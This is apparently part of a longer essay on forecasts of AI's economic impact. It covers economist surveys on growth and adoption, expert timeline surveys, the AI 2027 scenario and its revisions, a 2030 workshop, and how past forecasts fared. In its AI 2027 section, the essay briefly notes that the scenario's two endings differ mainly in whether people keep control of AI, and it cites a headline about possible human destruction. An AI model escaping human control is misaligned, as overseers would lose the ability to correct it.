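The median economist in the survey also expected people to use generative AI in 8% of work hours in 2030 if progress is slow, 13% if it is moderate and 24% if it is rapid. Economists therefore link adoption quite strongly to capability, but even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks, they expect people to work about three quarters of their hours without it in 2030. They expect its use in that scenario to reach 62% of work hours in 2050.

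These percentages are a poor measure of full automation, because an insurance claim that AI settles alone adds nothing to the hours in which people use AI. An insurer that automated all its claims could report fewer such hours than one whose adjusters used a chatbot all day.

The economists' overall forecast was that American workers would use generative AI in 10% of their work hours in 2030. The share was 6.3% in the spring of 2026, according to the survey by Bick and colleagues. If it keeps growing at its average pace since late 2024, it will pass 10% in early 2029. The forecast therefore implies no acceleration, although the same economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress.

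Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. The reliability of many of these forecasts therefore depends on how closely AI resembles those earlier technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists other reasons, including shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

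### What experts disagree about

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite.

Two hypothetical economists, Anna and Ben, disagree about how likely rapid progress is and about how fast the economy would grow with or without it. Anna gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects growth of 3% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Ben gives it a 20% chance, and expects growth of 5% if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. Anna's overall forecast is 2.1% and Ben's is 3.4%. If Anna adopted Ben's probability and kept her own growth figures, her forecast would rise to only 2.2%. If she kept her probability and adopted his growth figures, it would rise to 3.2%, so most of the gap between their forecasts comes from their different growth figures.

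Karger and colleagues did a similar calculation for all the economists. They split the total variation in the forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variation | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 79% | 57% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16% | 40% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 3% |
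| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation comes from people's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between people is about what would happen in a given scenario.

Much of this disagreement seems to be about the effects of AI, because economists' forecasts differ more under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Some of it might be about other things, such as immigration, but that would spread the forecasts about equally in both scenarios. The middle half of economists' forecasts for growth to 2030 runs from 1.5% to 2.2% if progress is slow and from 2.9% to 4.5% if it is rapid. For participation in 2050, the same range is 3.5 percentage points wide under slow progress and 10 points wide under rapid progress.

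The tiny share attributed to disagreement about AI progress depends on how much people think rapid progress would affect growth. Most of these economists expect it to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so raising its probability from 10% to 20% adds only 0.1 points to the overall forecast. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring growth of 20% a year, the same change would add almost two points. The share might therefore be quite different in a group with more such people.

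The conclusion is also much better supported for 2030 than for 2050, because the scenarios stop at the end of 2030. For the 2050 figures, respondents had to decide for themselves what AI would be able to do over the next 20 years. One economist wrote that AI's state in 2030 "has very little bearing" on its state in 2050. If two people agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about AI in 2045, the calculation counts this as disagreement about the economy.

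### Whether the scenarios already include deployment

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep it from being used for all of it. A capability counted only if AI could do the task about as reliably as a professional, with computing costs no higher than the professional's pay. The scenarios therefore describe something closer to the point at which AI can compete with workers on cost than the point at which it can first do the work. Respondents who expected a long delay before adoption could not attribute it to AI costing more to run than a worker, whereas cost could have explained a delay with early tractors.

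Parts of the rapid description go further and imply that firms have already deployed a lot of AI by 2030. Its self-driving taxis are 99.9% safer than cars with human drivers, which would be hard to establish until a great many of them were on the road. Its AI agents run a publishing company and a film studio as skilfully as highly competent chief executives. A respondent who took these details literally would assume this deployment, while one who followed the instructions would not. Their forecasts might differ for that reason alone, and the calculation would again count the difference as disagreement about the economy.

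A superforecaster who took part describes a similar difficulty in the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). In a later version of the survey, the author gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, while the median superforecaster expected about 2.5%. The author thinks disagreement about how fast AI will spread could explain most of this gap for 2030. But for forecasts more than ten years ahead, the author rejects the distinction between capability and diffusion, because capable AI could create new companies run mostly by AI.

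The same author suspects that most respondents never considered how the AI in the rapid scenario would change the speed of its own adoption. If so, the survey can't tell us whether AGI would spread faster than electricity, because many respondents may have assumed the answer. Many of their written reasons cite past technologies, which fits this suspicion. Some respondents did adjust for how AI differs from those technologies. One economist noted that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to be faster and forecast growth of 4% by 2030 under rapid progress.

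The blog post also notes that the respondents may not be representative. Only 30 of the 2,209 people at AI companies on the researchers' list completed the survey. People who expected AI to transform the economy soon may have been too busy building it to spend eight hours on a questionnaire. They may instead have been more eager to share their expectations, which would bias the results the other way.

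### A second panel with shorter timelines

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys a group of experts every month, asked a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. AI experts gave it 23%, compared with 15% in the main survey.

The economic forecasts hardly differed. Overall, economists on both panels expected growth of 2.5% a year to 2030. Under rapid progress, economists on the new panel expected 3.0%, slightly less than the 3.3% in the main survey. This suggests that economists can become much more optimistic about AI without changing their economic forecasts for 2030 much, though the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the panels contain different people.

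The new panel also included 51 computer scientists, who expected larger effects from the same AI. Under rapid progress, their median forecasts were growth of 5% a year to 2030 and participation of 50% in 2050, compared with the economists' 3% and 55%.

### The 69-year gap

The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. These dates seem to imply a delay of nearly 70 years between capability and automation.

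The 69 years between these dates should not include any adoption lag, because the survey defined full automation as the point when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues still read the gap as an adoption lag, and it could be one. AT&T took 59 years to get from its first dial telephones to its last local operator, and full automation would require even the slowest employers to finish.

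The gap could instead come from wording. Respondents asked about tasks may think of things like writing code, while those asked about occupations may think of surgeons, priests and judges. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the survey's framing of a question could move the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stayed the same. A shift of that size would explain less than a quarter of the gap, though switching from tasks to occupations may have a larger effect.

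Taken literally, the answers are incoherent, since machines that could do every task could do every job. The inconsistency probably arose partly because the word "occupation" led people to think about law, trust and adoption, even though the survey's instructions were to ignore these.

The gap is also unstable. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart. The gap then shrank by 35 years, but firms did not become that much faster at adopting technology within a year, so this survey does not give a reliable estimate of the diffusion gap.

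A newer round, from December 2024, included over 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI solved one in September 2026. This milestone was one of the harder ones to predict, but the error is another reason to be wary of the researchers' dates for the distant future.

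### AI 2027 as a single path

Unlike a survey of probabilities, a written scenario can show how one event leads to another. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month.

| Date in the story | In the laboratory | In the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI speeds up AI research | A cheaper model takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work |
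| March 2027 | AI codes better than any person | The company keeps this model to itself |
| July 2027 | Research accelerates | The company releases a cheap remote worker, and firms almost stop hiring programmers |
| September 2027 | AI does AI research better than any person | Customers still have only the weaker model |
| End of 2027 | AI becomes superintelligent | Adoption is still far behind capability |
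| 2028 | Superintelligent AI plans industrial production | AI directs the building of robots and factories in special economic zones |

In the scenario, AI automates research before most other work. For much of 2027, the company gains more from using its best models for research than from selling them, so the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for widens. The gap then closes quickly, partly because AI has become good enough to manage the expansion, and partly because the US government fears losing to China and removes the rules that would slow the expansion.

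A reader can dispute each of these steps separately, whereas a survey answer such as "24% of work hours in 2030" contains no steps to dispute. Someone might accept that AI will automate AI research in a year or two but doubt that a government would exempt whole regions from ordinary regulation. Someone else might accept both but argue that insurers would still need months to check an AI's decisions.

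The authors have since revised their dates in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that they moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and forecast superintelligence for 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that even when they published, the authors had expected it to take until after 2027.

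A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" going from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This defines a capability by what an employer would choose, so it comes close to an economic threshold for software engineering at AI companies.

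*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. If that pace held steady, events that the scenario sets at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, so a small early delay could grow. The authors also changed their model to include the time needed to train new systems, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

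These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without the kind of pause or government restriction that laboratories experienced in 2026. A forecast of what will actually happen would therefore have to give somewhat later dates.

### What a single story hides

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Suppose a scenario needs six events to happen in order, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario has only a 26% chance. If one of the events has a 30% chance instead, the total falls to 10%. A reader would not know which event was doubtful, because the author describes them all as if they happened.

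The dates can also mislead. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely path, and that their median forecast was later. The title made it easy to mistake 2027 for their central estimate.

A single scenario also cannot show how strongly AGI and automation are linked. In *AI 2027* both arrive quickly. To judge how much automation depends on AGI, a reader would need another scenario in which the same AI arrives but governments keep their rules, and perhaps one in which AI progress stalls but firms continue to adopt existing AI. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they differ mainly in whether people keep control of AI.

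In October 2024, 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters met in Boston for the two-day Threshold 2030 workshop to work out the consequences of three assumed levels of AI capability in 2030. At the lowest level, AI was an improved version of the chatbots of the time. At the middle level, it outperformed people on 95% of well-defined tasks but still needed supervision. At the highest, it was a drop-in replacement for people in nearly all jobs.

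The participants wrote about what each level would do to jobs, prices and politics. For the highest level, some described unemployment of 40% and governments paying everyone a basic income. Others expected even very capable AI to spread unevenly because of poor infrastructure and slow-moving institutions. One group drew a diagram of what would determine how much cognitive work AI automated by 2030. The group chose four main causes, all of which can change even if the best AI's abilities stay the same: who has access to AI, how governments regulate it, how well firms implement it and what it costs.

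The same people then made numerical forecasts for 2030 based on their own expectations, without assuming any of the three levels. They expected much milder changes than in their stories, with 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians and a small rise in unemployment. The stories and the forecasts are consistent if the participants thought the highest level was unlikely by 2030. But the participants gave no probabilities for the stories, so nobody can check whether that explains the difference or whether people become more cautious when they have to write down a number.

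### How forecasts have done so far

Todd compared forecasts about AI with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The errors were much larger for AI capabilities than for events outside the laboratories.

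| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: FrontierMath score | Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability: LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Capability: length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most expected three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours by April 2026 |
| Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters expected $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
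| Adoption: share of work done with AI's help | Most expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most expected no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were already higher than most people's. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

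Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The one large miss was on a test of hacking skills, where AI did 20 percentage points better than expected. The biggest errors in mathematics came in 2026, when progress was faster than most people had thought possible.

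This record is some evidence that capability and economic effects are only loosely linked over a year or two. AI became far more capable than expected, adoption was moderately higher than expected, and GDP and employment went on much as before, as people who expect slow diffusion would have predicted. But the adoption figure is from the end of 2025, before the models behind the biggest surprises came out, and programmers' use of AI rose steeply in spring 2026. Test scores may also exaggerate how much more useful AI has become to a business such as an insurer.

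The record also covers only unconditional forecasts, and the conditional ones in the survey by Karger and colleagues are much harder to score. If the panel decides in 2030 that progress was moderate, the economists' forecasts of what would happen under rapid progress can never be checked.

AI might eventually help with such questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The first open problem on Alexander's list is whether these systems can also make good conditional forecasts.
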